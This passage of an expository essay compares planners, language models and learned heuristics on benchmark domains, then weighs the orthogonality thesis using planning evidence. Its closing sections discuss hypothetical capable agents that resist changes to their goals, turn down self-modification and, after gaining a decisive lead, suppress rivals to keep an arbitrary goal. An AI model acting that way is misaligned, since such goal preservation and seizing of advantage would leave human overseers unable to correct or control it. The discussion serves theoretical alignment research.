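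| Names in the files | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 204 | 205 | 155 | 157 |
| Random strings | 204 | 152 | 146 | 93 |

GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA overall, but the two did well in different domains. GPT-5 solved 83 of the 90 tasks in Spanner and Childsnack, while LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. The models wrote long plans without errors, some with more than 500 steps.

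Renaming makes no difference to LAMA, because its heuristics don't use the meanings of names. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks after the renaming and DeepSeek R1 solved two fifths fewer, so both had relied on familiar words such as "block" or "truck". Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly as many tasks as before but did much more reasoning on the renamed versions. In Blocks World it solved 28 renamed tasks, compared with 21 of the originals. The researchers don't explain this increase.

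These scores describe models from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. Whatever its score, a language model may return a plan that fails, so someone has to check each plan with a separate program, as Corrêa and colleagues did. It also uses far more computing power than a planner. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, while LAMA ran with a limit of 8 GiB.

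### What automatic specialization costs

Language models can write heuristics cheaply. DeepSeek R1 generated 200 heuristics for eight domains for about $6, or 77 cents per domain, and took five to seven hours per domain. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took about five minutes and cost nine cents per domain, but its heuristics solved 77 fewer tasks. Evolving a general heuristic cost between $16 and $33 per run on average. By contrast, a user who asks a language model for plans pays again for every task, and the GPT-5 experiments alone cost about $100.

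Testing heuristics can take more computing time than writing them. Trying 25 heuristics on 99 tasks would take 206 processor hours per domain if every run took its full five minutes, though many runs finish sooner. Some of that time goes to heuristics that don't work. Of DeepSeek R1's heuristics, 8.5% crashed on every training task, as did 64.5% of those written by the small model trained to imitate it.

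Someone also has to supply the training tasks. A generator program can produce them for a standard benchmark, but a company with a new domain would have to write such a program or collect past problems. A person with one unusual problem has no training tasks, so a general planner is still the obvious choice. With a steady supply of tasks, if a heuristic took six hours to generate and saves ten minutes per task, it would save as much time as it took to generate after 36 tasks, not counting testing, compared with 240 tasks for the hand-written rule in the earlier example.

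A heuristic that does well in training may also depend on details that all the training tasks share. DeepSeek R1's heuristic for Spanner looks for a worker named "bob", because the example tasks used that name. If the worker has any other name, the function returns infinity for every state, and a search that discards such states finds no plan. The heuristic also counts every loose nut, whether or not the goal requires tightening it. Neither assumption appears in the domain file, and testing on more tasks of the same kind would not reveal either one.

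## What happens when the goal changes and the world does not

Planning competitions mostly measure how well a planner handles new domains. In 2002, Long and Fox used 26 domains with about 20 tasks in each. The tasks within a domain differed in their objects, starting positions and goals all at once, so the results don't isolate how much efficiency a planner loses by accepting any goal. Measuring that loss requires experiments that keep the world the same and change only the goal.

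### Which computations depend on the goal

Much of a planner's preparation doesn't involve the goal. A planner needs little more than the actions and the initial state to list the actions with particular objects filled in, group facts that exclude one another, and build the causal graph. A user who changed only the goal could keep most of these results.

Even a heuristic's computation is partly independent of the goal. h-add first computes the cost of reaching every fact from the current state, and uses the goal only when it adds up the costs of the goal facts. At the start of the truck problem, the estimate for the original goal is 5. If the package has to go to A instead of C, the same list of costs gives 3. FF's planning graph also grows forward from the current state, and the goal determines when the graph stops growing and which actions the backward pass selects. FF and h-add already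 repeat these computations at every state, so a new goal adds no work per state.

LAMA finds its landmarks once per task by working backward from the goal, so it needs a new list for each goal. If the package must now go to A, "truck at C" and "package at C" are no longer landmarks, and "package at A" becomes one. Finding the new landmarks is usually quick compared with the search.

A pattern database depends much more heavily on the goal because every number in it is a distance to that goal. The table for the truck and one package, for example, records distances to "package at C and truck at A". The program can reuse this table for "package at A and truck at C" by swapping the names A and C before each lookup, since the three places lie in a line and the second goal mirrors the first. For "package at A and truck at A", the program has to build a new table.

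Rubik's Cube has far more symmetry. A program can relabel the pieces so that any complete colour pattern counts as the solved cube, and then use the old table. But relabelling doesn't help directly with a goal such as "a cross on every face", which many different positions satisfy, because the program would have to look up the distance to each of them and take the smallest.

HSPr, the backward planner by Bonet and Geffner, stores distances from the initial state. These distances remain valid when the goal changes, but not when the initial state does.

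The goal also affects how much symmetry a planner can exploit, so two goals of the same length in the same world can differ a great deal in difficulty. *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011), which describes the planner MIPS, gives an example with 10 cities, 10 trucks, 5 planes and 15 packages. MIPS considers 205 swaps of two objects of the same type, 105 of them between packages, and discards every swap that would change the goal. If all the packages have to go to the same city, all 105 package swaps remain. If the goal spreads the packages as evenly as possible over the ten cities, only five remain. MIPS uses the remaining swaps to skip equivalent actions, which cut the number of states it expanded by more than a factor of ten on some larger tasks in another domain.

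### A network that accepts any goal

The original DeepCubeA network estimates distances to one goal, fixed before training. Some training methods depend on having a fixed goal. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021), for example, describes a network trained on random scrambles that all start from a predefined goal.

*Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) introduced a successor called DeepCubeAg, whose network receives both the current state and a goal. For the cube, the goal specifies colours for some or all of the 54 stickers and uses a seventh value to mark those that may have any colour.

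To create a training example, the program starts from a scrambled cube, makes up to 30 random moves and records the resulting position. It then deletes a random selection of sticker colours, and the remaining colours become the goal. This guarantees that the goal is reachable. Training proceeds as for DeepCubeA, except that each estimate is for a particular goal. The cube network trained for two million rounds of 10,000 examples each.

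The two networks have nearly the same design, so comparing them on the standard goal roughly measures how much efficiency is lost by accepting any goal. The test used 1,000 scrambled cubes and 500 positions for each of two sliding-tile puzzles.

| Puzzle | Program | Solved | Average moves | Solutions of minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | Pattern databases | 100% | 20.67 | 100% |
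| Rubik's Cube | DeepCubeA | 100% | 21.50 | 60.3% |
| Rubik's Cube | DeepCubeAg | 100% | 22.03 | 35.0% |
| 15-Puzzle | Pattern databases | 100% | 52.02 | 100% |
| 15-Puzzle | DeepCubeA | 100% | 52.03 | 99.4% |
| 15-Puzzle | DeepCubeAg | 100% | 52.02 | 100% |
| 24-Puzzle | Pattern databases | 100% | 89.41 | 100% |
| 24-Puzzle | DeepCubeA | 100% | 89.49 | 97.0% |
| 24-Puzzle | DeepCubeAg | 100% | 90.47 | 55.2% |

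Accepting any goal did not reduce the number of puzzles solved. It made solutions about 2.5% longer on the cube and 1.1% longer on the 24-Puzzle, but did not lengthen them on the 15-Puzzle. The share of solutions that were as short as possible fell by much more than these percentages, so most of the longer solutions must have been only a few moves too long.

Some of the difference may come from the search. DeepCubeA generated 2.7 times as many states per cube as DeepCubeAg and 19 times as many per 24-Puzzle, and a wider search tends to find shorter solutions. The running times are harder to interpret because DeepCubeA also generated about five times as many states per second on all three puzzles, which suggests that the programs or the hardware differed. DeepCubeAg took 42 seconds per cube, compared with 24 for DeepCubeA, but was faster on both tile puzzles.

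Agostinelli and colleagues then gave DeepCubeAg 500 randomly generated goals for each puzzle. They couldn't test DeepCubeA on these goals because it would have needed more than a day of training for each one, or well over a year in total. They don't report how long DeepCubeAg took to train, but it needed to train only once per puzzle.

For comparison, they ran Fast Downward with three heuristics. The table shows the best result among the three, with 200 seconds allowed per problem.

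| Puzzle | Goals | DeepCubeAg | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | standard | 100% | 0% |
| Rubik's Cube | random | 99.4% | 33.8% |
| 15-Puzzle | standard | 100% | 80.8% |
| 15-Puzzle | random | 100% | 89.2% |
| 24-Puzzle | standard | 100% | 1.0% |
| 24-Puzzle | random | 99.6% | 26.0% |

Fast Downward did better on the random goals because many of them were easier. A random goal could specify anywhere from none of the stickers to all of them, and DeepCubeAg's solutions for the cube averaged only 15 moves. Fast Downward used A*, as in the experiment by Muppasani and colleagues, so a greedy search might have solved more. Fast Downward also had no graphics processors, while DeepCubeAg had two.

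On the Rubik's Cube and the 24-Puzzle, accepting any goal reduced performance far less than accepting any domain. DeepCubeAg matched the success rate of a network trained for one goal, while a planner with no training on the puzzle solved almost no instances. The difference was much smaller on Sokoban levels with four boxes, where DeepCubeAg and Fast Downward with the FF heuristic both solved every level. Fast Downward took a third of the time, and its solutions were about 4% longer.

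*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a tool for training such networks in other domains. Users supply the rules of the domain, a way to generate problems, a test for whether a state meets a goal, and the network's design. The goal can be a property, such as a chemical property of a molecule, even if nobody knows which molecule has it. Each domain still requires separate training.

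### Five goals for the same cube

Agostinelli and colleagues used answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to express goals such as "a cross on every face". A user writes a few rules that define a cross, and a solver turns them into a list of sticker colours. DeepCubeAg searches for a position with those colours, and if the search fails, the solver produces another list.

DeepCubeAg used the same trained network for five different goals on the cube and reached each goal from all 100 starting positions tested.

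| Goal | Average moves | Lists tried | Search time (solved cube = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved cube | 24.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross in the centre's colour on all six faces | 13.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Checkerboards on two opposite faces | 23.9 | 1 | 1 |
| A cup shape next to a single-coloured ring | 18.0 | 27.7 | 55 |
| Cup shapes on four faces | 24.3 | 42.5 | 85 |

A solved cube has a cross on every face, so a program given that pattern as its goal could reach it by solving the cube. DeepCubeAg found positions about half as far away as the solved cube, which suggests that its network estimates the distance to the nearest position that meets the goal.

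The cup goals took much longer because DeepCubeAg had to try dozens of lists, some of which may have described positions that no sequence of turns can produce. Searching for each list took only about twice as long as searching for the solved cube, so most of the extra time went into finding a list that the program could reach.

In Sokoban, one of the new goals was to make every box immovable, and DeepCubeAg achieved it from all 100 starting positions. A conventional Sokoban solver would be badly suited to this goal because it treats an immovable box away from its target as a dead end. So advice can depend on the goal as well as the domain. DeepSeek R1's heuristic for Spanner has this dependence on the goal, while TLPlan's rule about good towers avoids it for ordinary Blocks World goals.

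### When the real objective is in the scoring rule

The 2002 competition included 20 Satellite tasks whose stated goals were almost all trivial. Most required only that each satellite end up pointing at a particular target. The organisers scored the plans by how much data the satellites collected. Two general planners and two hand-tailored ones attempted the tasks.

FF's plans collected no data, and MIPS's collected a little on some tasks. TLPlan's and SHOP2's plans collected far more, in amounts so similar that Long and Fox thought both planners might be close to the maximum or using similar methods. All four planners received credit for solving all 20 tasks, so coverage did not measure this difference.

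Hoffmann explains FF's result in *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011). FF could minimise the total cost of a plan's actions only if no action had a negative cost. Expressing "collect as much data as possible" as a cost to minimise means giving a negative cost to taking a picture, so FF rejected the scoring rule and planned only for the stated goals. According to Hoffmann, the tasks had no stated goals, and FF returned an empty plan every time. This conflicts with the organisers' description of the tasks, but in both accounts FF collected no data.

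People could read the scoring rule and write advice for TLPlan and SHOP2 that led to taking pictures. Part of the two planners' advantage therefore came from people turning the objective into instructions a planner could follow. The result doesn't show that FF's search would have failed if someone had expressed the objective in a form FF accepted.

Even an objective that FF accepts can slow it down. In Rovers, FF solved none of the 20 tasks when it tried to minimise the number of times the rovers recharged, although its faster mode, which ignored this objective, solved the smaller ones. In DriverLog, FF solved only five tasks when it tried to minimise a combination of time and distance. In another version of DriverLog, a truck's fuel use depended on the square of its load, and the objective combined time and fuel. FF solved as many tasks in that version with the objective as without it.

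Hoffmann suspected that an objective helps the search when lower remaining cost usually means the goal is closer. The number of recharges guides the search poorly because it is only weakly related to how much work remains. He had no precise definition of this property, and found the difference between the two DriverLog objectives harder to explain.

### Turning preferences into ordinary goals

A soft goal is a fact that has value if a plan achieves it, but the plan does not have to achieve it. The utility of a plan is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions, so a planner has to decide which soft goals are worth achieving. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) showed that any planner that handles action costs can make this decision after a simple translation, even though the decision seems to require a different kind of search.

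Suppose that delivering the package to C is worth 10, having the truck at A is worth 1, and neither is compulsory. The translation divides the plan into a normal phase, in which all the original actions are available, and a final phase that settles each soft goal. It adds these actions:

- **end:** switches permanently from the normal phase to the final phase, at no cost.
- **collect(*p*):** settles the soft goal *p* if *p* is true, at no cost.
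- **forgo(*p*):** settles *p* if *p* is false, at a cost equal to the value of *p*.

The new task has an ordinary goal, which is to settle every soft goal. A plan can always settle a soft goal, either by achieving it or by taking a penalty for missing it.

| Plan | Cost of driving and handling | Value achieved | Utility | Cost after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
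| Deliver the package and stay at C | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Deliver the package and return to A | 6 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

In every row, the utility and the new cost add up to 11, the total value of both soft goals. The cheapest plan in the new task therefore always has the highest utility in the old one. Here the truck should deliver the package and stay at C, because the return trip costs 2 and is worth only 1.

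With *m* soft goals, the translation adds 2*m* + 1 actions and at most 3*m* + 2 facts. The truck task grows from 10 actions and 7 facts to 15 of each. Plans become *m* + 1 steps longer.

If the planner can settle the *m* soft goals in any order, each original state can occur in the final phase with any subset of them settled, which multiplies the number of reachable states by 2^*m* + 1. Keyder and Geffner prescribe a fixed order, which reduces the factor to *m* + 2. With this order, the truck task grows from 12 states to 48. With 20 soft goals, the factor is 22 instead of about a million.

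Researchers tested a translation of soft goals into ordinary goals on the 2008 competition's tasks for planners that maximise utility. Among planners that had to find the best plan, the strongest specialised entrant solved 71 of 180 tasks, while an ordinary optimal planner solved 78 after translation. Among planners that could return any plan, LAMA found the best or joint best plan on 97 of 110 translated tasks, while the best specialised planner did so on 34. Accepting soft goals therefore did not reduce overall performance in these tests, probably because researchers had put more work into ordinary planners.

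An earlier experiment had favoured a specialised planner. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to the lack of a fixed order and to a heuristic so uninformative that the general planner gave up every soft goal. A planner can make the same mistake in the truck task, where the shortest translated plan has three steps: end the normal phase, collect the value of having the truck at A, and forgo the delivery. A planner that counts steps and stops at its first plan would probably return this one, although it costs 10 and the best plan costs 5.

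The same method works for combinations of facts and for penalties. A penalty of 10 for ending with both *p* and *q* true is equivalent to a reward of 10 for ending with at least one of them false. The data-collection objective in Satellite would also fit if each picture counted once, with a value equal to its size. Each missed picture would then add its value to the plan's cost, and no action would need a negative cost. The planner would still have to handle the satellites' limited memory.

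### Goals about the whole course of a plan

Some goals concern what happens before the final state. Suppose the package has to pass through A for inspection before it is delivered to C. The final state doesn't show whether this happened, so the task needs a new fact, "package has been at A". Unloading the package at A adds this fact, and nothing deletes it. Once the new fact is part of the goal, an ordinary planner can solve the task.

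Requiring the inspection adds one fact and no actions. The number of reachable states rises from 12 to 21, because the planner must distinguish states before the inspection from states after it. The shortest plan grows from six steps to ten, since the truck has to take the package to A, unload it and load it again. A rule that the truck must never visit a certain place works similarly, using a fact that is true at the start and becomes false if the truck goes there. The goal requires that fact to be true at the end.

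More complicated conditions need more such records. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) presents a polynomial translation into standard planning for goals written in a version of temporal logic that describes the past from the end of the plan. The search can still become hard even though the description grows only polynomially. Each record can take two values, so twenty independent records could multiply the number of states by about a million.

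### Which goals a planner accepts

*Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) classifies goals by whether they are compulsory or optional, whether they are qualitative or quantitative, and whether the solution must be optimal. Existing planners handle much of this range, but not all of it in the same way.

| Kind of goal | What a planner needs |
|---|---|
| Facts that must be true at the end | no translation |
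| Optional facts with values | the soft-goal translation and support for action costs |
| Conditions on the course of the plan | extra facts that record what has happened |
| Quantities, such as a temperature between 15 and 20 degrees | support for numbers |
| A score that can grow without limit | an objective with a limit or a deadline |

Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, but *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* notes that planning with numerical conditions and effects is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every such task. Many practical tasks are still solvable because their numbers behave more simply. A task with no limit on its score may also have no best plan. If a truck earned a point for each delivery and could keep delivering forever, more deliveries could always raise the score of any finite plan.

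A planner is also limited by the facts in its domain file. The truck domain has no fact for whether a package is dry or a customer is satisfied, so no translation can produce those goals until someone adds the facts and describes how actions affect them. "Goal-agnostic" therefore means that a planner accepts any goal that can be expressed in its notation with the facts in its model, though some may be harder to reach than others.

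## What the evidence implies for general optimizers with limited computation

Planners accept a wide range of goals, but some philosophers and AI researchers make a much broader claim, that an agent of almost any ability could have almost any goal. They call this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats ability and goals as independent, like the two axes of a graph.

### The thesis and its strong form

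Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put forward the orthogonality thesis for artificial agents. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so an agent can be highly intelligent even if its goal seems pointless, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible. He argues that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal, with a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so giving an agent a particular goal could still be difficult in practice.

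In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version that excludes goals referring to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. For example, an agent that needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was could not function.

The *Orthogonality Thesis* page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent doesn't have to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that its only difficulty is working out which actions would achieve the goal. Neither form limits how much more computation one goal may require than another.

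Arbital illustrates "tractable" with an example in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. No payment would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and the strong form doesn't imply that an agent could achieve goals like that. But the strong form would be false if agents had special trouble *keeping* a tractable goal, for instance because they could pursue paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are.

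### An argument from planners

Planners seem to support the thesis, by an argument with three premises:

1. One program can accept many different goals.
2. The program remains effective whichever of these goals it receives.
3. A far more capable agent could also have these two properties.

If all three are true, a far more capable agent could pursue almost any goal effectively. The strength of this conclusion depends on what "effectively" means.

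| Reading | What it requires for each goal |
|---|---|
| Existence | Some possible agent achieves the goal, however much computation it needs. |
| Bounded overhead | Some agent achieves it with at most a fixed multiple of the computation that a program built for the purpose would need. |
| Competition | Some agent with the goal keeps up with specialists and other rivals that have the same resources. |

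The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano encountered this ambiguity in the comments on Arbital's page. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the efficiency approaches 100% as the agents become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if 50% efficiency was enough.

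Christiano also estimated how a 5% disadvantage would affect a race between two projects. If each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction, the disadvantaged project still has about a 48% chance of being ahead. By the same calculation, a project with a 2.6-fold disadvantage, equal to TLPlan's lead over FF on small tasks, has about one chance in six, and a project with a tenfold disadvantage has about one in a hundred. A planner's speed is not the same as a project's productivity, but by this calculation an agent with a bounded overhead can still lose almost every race.

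### An unknown world and an unknown goal

If a general agent needs 100 times as much computation as an agent built for one particular world, whatever goal they share, then a general agent that maximizes paperclips is no worse off than one with any other goal. This inefficiency limits what general optimizers can do, but it doesn't make their ability depend on their goals. To test whether some goals require more computation than others, an experiment has to vary the goal while holding knowledge of the world constant. Most of the planning experiments varied the knowledge and held the goal constant.

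| Comparison | Result | Which cost it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TLPlan and FF, 2002 | TLPlan 2.6 times as fast on small classical tasks | unknown world |
| TALPlanner and System R, 2000 | 500 blocks in about a second, against 50 blocks in about 1,000 seconds | unknown world |
| Heuristics written for each domain and the FF heuristic | 53% more tasks solved in the same program | mostly unknown world |
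| Sokoban program with and without most of its special knowledge | 90 levels against 65 | both |
| DeepCubeA and standard planners on the cube | 200 cubes against at most 123 | both |
| DeepCubeA and DeepCubeAg on the cube | equal success, with solutions 2.5% longer for DeepCubeAg | unknown goal |
| Planners built for soft goals and ordinary optimal planners | 71 tasks against 78 | unfamiliar kind of goal |

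In the Sokoban and cube comparisons, the stronger programs knew both the rules and the goal in advance, so the gaps reflect both advantages. The large gaps all appear in rows where the general program lacked knowledge of the world. In the two rows that isolate the effect of knowing the goal in advance, the general program lost little or nothing, although those results come from a few puzzles and one competition.

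A planner that accepts every goal also does more than the thesis requires, because the thesis allows a different agent for each goal. If a single program handles every goal with little loss of efficiency, fixing any goal in it produces a suitable agent. If accepting every goal makes a program much less efficient, the thesis may still be true, because someone could build a separate agent for each goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose goals can concern only its own sensory data. It would be hard to give AIXI-tl the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world, but that counts against the thesis only if every other efficient design has the same limitation.

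### Whether such agents can exist

If computation is unlimited, even a crude planner satisfies the first two premises. Breadth-first search, for example, accepts any goal its notation can express and finds a plan whenever one exists, but it would need an impractical amount of time and memory to solve the truck problem with twenty packages.

Armstrong begins his case for more capable agents in much the same way, with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it works with any reward signal. Armstrong then imagines a super-agent of this kind, with some goal G, designing an agent for our world that has the same goal. If the super-agent succeeds, an efficient agent with goal G can exist, even though the super-agent can't.

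Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that for some goal G the super-agent must fail, and so must a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build such an agent. Armstrong adds that, on this view, the society could not even achieve G by its own efforts, since a society that pursues a goal is itself a kind of agent.

The thought experiment does not prove that an efficient design exists. A super-agent would find the best possible design, but for some goals even that design might be poor, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong does show that a critic has to claim a lot, namely that there is a tractable goal that no motivated society could organise itself to pursue. That would be surprising, given how many odd things people have organised themselves to do.

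*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects to the use of AIXI because its performance depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the theoretical computer that interprets its hypotheses. A different choice can make AIXI behave arbitrarily well or badly. The paper concludes that intelligence can't be separated from embodiment. But one good choice is enough for an agent to exist, and a bad choice looks more like wrong assumptions about the world than a difficulty with any particular goal.

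Christiano considers the case of unbounded agents the only robust argument for the thesis, and points out that it has no bearing on efficiency. Evidence from planners has the same limitation. It makes the existence claim easy to believe, but that was already the easiest of the three claims to accept.

### Heuristics that carry over between goals

An agent with limited computation needs guidance for its search but can't rebuild that guidance from scratch for every goal. johnswentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* that it doesn't have to, because good heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

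Physical laws, money, time and roads constrain nearly everything an agent does in a given environment, and usually the same few constraints matter most, so an agent can reuse the same shortcut for many tasks. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store has to find a free hour, pass near a shop, have fuel in the car and get home before the frozen food melts. If time is the scarcest of these, a good approach is to pick a free hour first and then consider the other constraints. The same person can plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema this way. Similarly, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which provides some guidance from any starting point to any destination.

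A general method for producing heuristics carries over between goals, even though a particular heuristic may not. The delete relaxation, for example, produces an estimate for any goal from the same action lists, but the accuracy of the estimate can change with the goal. In the truck problem, the FF heuristic's initial estimate of 4 would be exactly right if the truck didn't have to return to A. Some advice even becomes harmful under a different goal, such as the Sokoban rule against stuck boxes when the goal is to make every box immovable.

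johnswentworth has a further argument that applies even to an agent with a single final goal. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and each of these is a search problem with its own goal. An agent that breaks problems down in this way needs a search procedure that accepts many goals. He expects training to favour one compact procedure of this kind over a large collection of special ones, because training tends to find compact solutions.

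This makes it less likely that flexibility about goals takes a lot of extra computation. It is weaker support for the claim about almost *any* goal, because a capable agent's intermediate goals are mostly ordinary ones, such as being in a certain place or having enough money. An agent could be good at achieving those and still have trouble with a final goal of an unusual form.

### What it costs to keep the goal separate

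In a classical planner, the model of the world, the search procedure and the goal are separate, so a user can replace any one of them and keep the other two. Many learning systems lack this separation. A system trained by model-free reinforcement learning, such as DQN on Atari games, learns directly which action is worth most in each situation. What it learns depends on the reward used in training and may be useless if that reward changes.

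People build such systems because planning before every move takes a lot of computation. A network trained for one reward can reduce computation further by ignoring everything about the world that doesn't affect that reward. A system that might receive any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant now but could matter later, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for the present goal. On this view, completely separating planner, model and goal is one extreme of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, and there is no reason to expect efficient agents to have that structure.

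The truck problem shows how large the difference can be. With one package there are 12 states, so a table of the best action in every state has 12 entries for a single goal and 144 if any state could be the goal. With twenty packages, a table for one goal has about 3 trillion entries, and one covering every possible goal has about 10^25. A planner searches anew for each task instead of storing either table.

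DeepCubeAg shows that good designs exist between general planners and domain-specific solvers. Its network combines knowledge of the cube with knowledge of how to solve it. It accepts any goal, yet its design is nearly the same as DeepCubeA's, so it evidently doesn't store a separate answer for each goal. The result doesn't show how steep the trade-off is in other domains, because the cube's rules are the same for every goal. Different goals may also need much the same skills, such as one that requires turning the top face and one that requires turning the bottom face.

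Even a steep trade-off between generality and efficiency would be more of a problem for flexible agents than for agents with strange goals. An agent built to make paperclips can also combine its knowledge with its goal and discard whatever it doesn't need for making paperclips. This makes it hard to redirect, but no harder than an equally specialised agent that cures diseases. The trade-off therefore weakens the premise that one efficient program can accept many goals, but has little effect on the strong thesis. It matters to anyone who hopes to build a capable agent first and choose its goal afterwards.

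### Goals in a changing vocabulary

A planner's goal consists of facts from the domain file, which never changes. A more capable agent would presumably revise its picture of the world as it learned. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post from April 2026, draws on Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis. Taylor holds that an agent's values can't be neatly separated from its beliefs and kept fixed while the beliefs improve with intelligence. An agent expresses its values in terms of what it thinks exists, so when greater intelligence changes that view, its values are liable to change too. "Oblique" means that goals depend on intelligence to some extent but need not converge on a single point.

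Suppose the delivery agent replaces its domain file with a more accurate one, in which a package is a collection of items that anyone can repack. The old goal, "package at C", no longer refers to anything in the file. The agent has to decide whether it has succeeded if the items arrive in a different box, or if all but one arrive, and the more accurate model may not settle this.

The best reply uses Arbital's own test. People earning a fortune from paperclips would also learn new physics, and they would keep making paperclips without much trouble. If they could translate the goal into the new physics, so could an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, and any remaining difficulty comes from the goal itself. This reply works well for ordinary cases but less well for borderline ones, because the people being paid can treat "does this count as a paperclip?" as a factual question about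 what the aliens will pay for, while an agent that values paperclips in themselves has no such fact to discover.

Limited computation also creates some correlation between an agent's ability and how consistent its preferences are. A simple agent lacks the computation to have perfectly consistent preferences over every outcome of a complicated world, while a very capable agent has reason to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. But consistency restricts only how preferences fit together, so an agent can want paperclips as consistently as anything else.

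Taylor's argument is therefore a real objection to the view of a capable agent as a planner with an unchanging goal in a separate file. How much it weakens the strong thesis depends on how often new knowledge forces a choice that the old goal doesn't settle. Classical planning experiments provide no evidence about how often this happens, because their vocabulary never changes.

### Competition and selection

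*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't produce human morality, but it disputes that an agent would still have such a goal after a long period of competition and self-improvement. To keep the goal, the agent has to preserve the concept of a paperclip through every change in its understanding, and go on caring about paperclips after it works out that the goal was an accident of its training. It also has to turn down changes that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly. The post argues that all this uses resources, so agents that value intelligence itself will tend to win.

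Arbital anticipates part of this. A paperclip maximizer can do science without valuing it, as long as it understands as well as its rivals do that science leads to more paperclips later. According to the post, such an agent will do research and gather resources, but its motives probably won't survive long reflection and repeated shocks.

Another reply is that selection can favour agents that think less. Computation uses energy and time, and beyond some point the benefit of more computation may not justify the extra energy and time. A reader of the post gives the example of ants, which are very successful without much intelligence, and suggests that small agents which copy themselves with few resources and change quickly might outcompete very clever ones. The post's defender answers that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment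 faster than ants can adapt. The example still shows that the most intelligent competitor doesn't always do best, and that which traits succeed depends on the environment.

The size of the disadvantage is also unknown. If keeping the goal takes a fixed amount of computation, that amount becomes a smaller share of the agent's resources as the agent grows. Christiano thinks it might take a constant fraction, for example because an agent has to prevent processes inside itself from trying to spread themselves. Suppose an agent uses 1% of its resources to keep its goal, and its growth rate is proportional to what is left. By the time a rival that puts all its resources into growth has grown a millionfold, the agent has grown about 870,000-fold. If it uses 10%, it has grown only about 250,000-fold. At 1%, the agent may remain a serious competitor for a very long time.

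An agent that gained a decisive lead early could also suppress its rivals, stop competing, and keep a goal that would have made it lose a longer contest. The post calls this the real crux and responds that keeping such a lead would itself require constant thought. That may be true, but that thought could serve the goal of making paperclips as well as any other goal.

It is also unclear which goals would be at a disadvantage. The post singles out narrow goals like making paperclips, but Christiano thought human values were a much more likely candidate, partly because complicated goals might take slightly more work to pursue. If he is right, a failure of the strong thesis would be a problem for people who want to build an AI that shares human values.

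The evidence from planners supports the argument least on the competitive reading, because planning competitions provide almost no evidence about whether one goal is at a disadvantage against another. The programs in a contest have different knowledge but work on the same tasks with the same goals, so TLPlan's win over FF didn't test this. The strong thesis is also a claim about possible designs, so it could be true even if competition eliminated most of the goals it allows.

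### Agents that have to learn their model

Every planner in these comparisons received a correct and complete list of actions, in a world small enough to describe in a file. Agents in the real world mostly have to find out what their actions do, so the premise about far more capable agents is the weakest of the three.

Planners can relax some of the assumptions without being tied to particular goals. Geffner describes a method for problems in which the agent doesn't know the full situation. In Wumpus, for example, an agent looks for gold on a grid with hidden pits and a monster, and senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster. The method turns this into a classical task by letting the planner assume that each observation will turn out conveniently. The agent follows the plan until an observation contradicts it, then records what it has seen and plans again. The method solves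 problems on 15-by-15 grids consistently and very fast. If the problem has no dead ends and meets one further technical condition, the agent will reach the goal in a bounded number of steps. Other planners don't need a list of preconditions and effects, and instead use a simulator that shows only what each action leads to.

In both cases, however, someone still supplies a correct model of how the world works. Geffner wrote in 2018 that learning a model from a stream of actions and partial observations remained difficult. Even identifying the variables is a problem, since a program that watches an Atari screen has to discover that it shows objects and that collisions matter. The language models that wrote whole plans in 2025 were much more general learners than the ones he had in mind, but they too received a correct domain file with each task.

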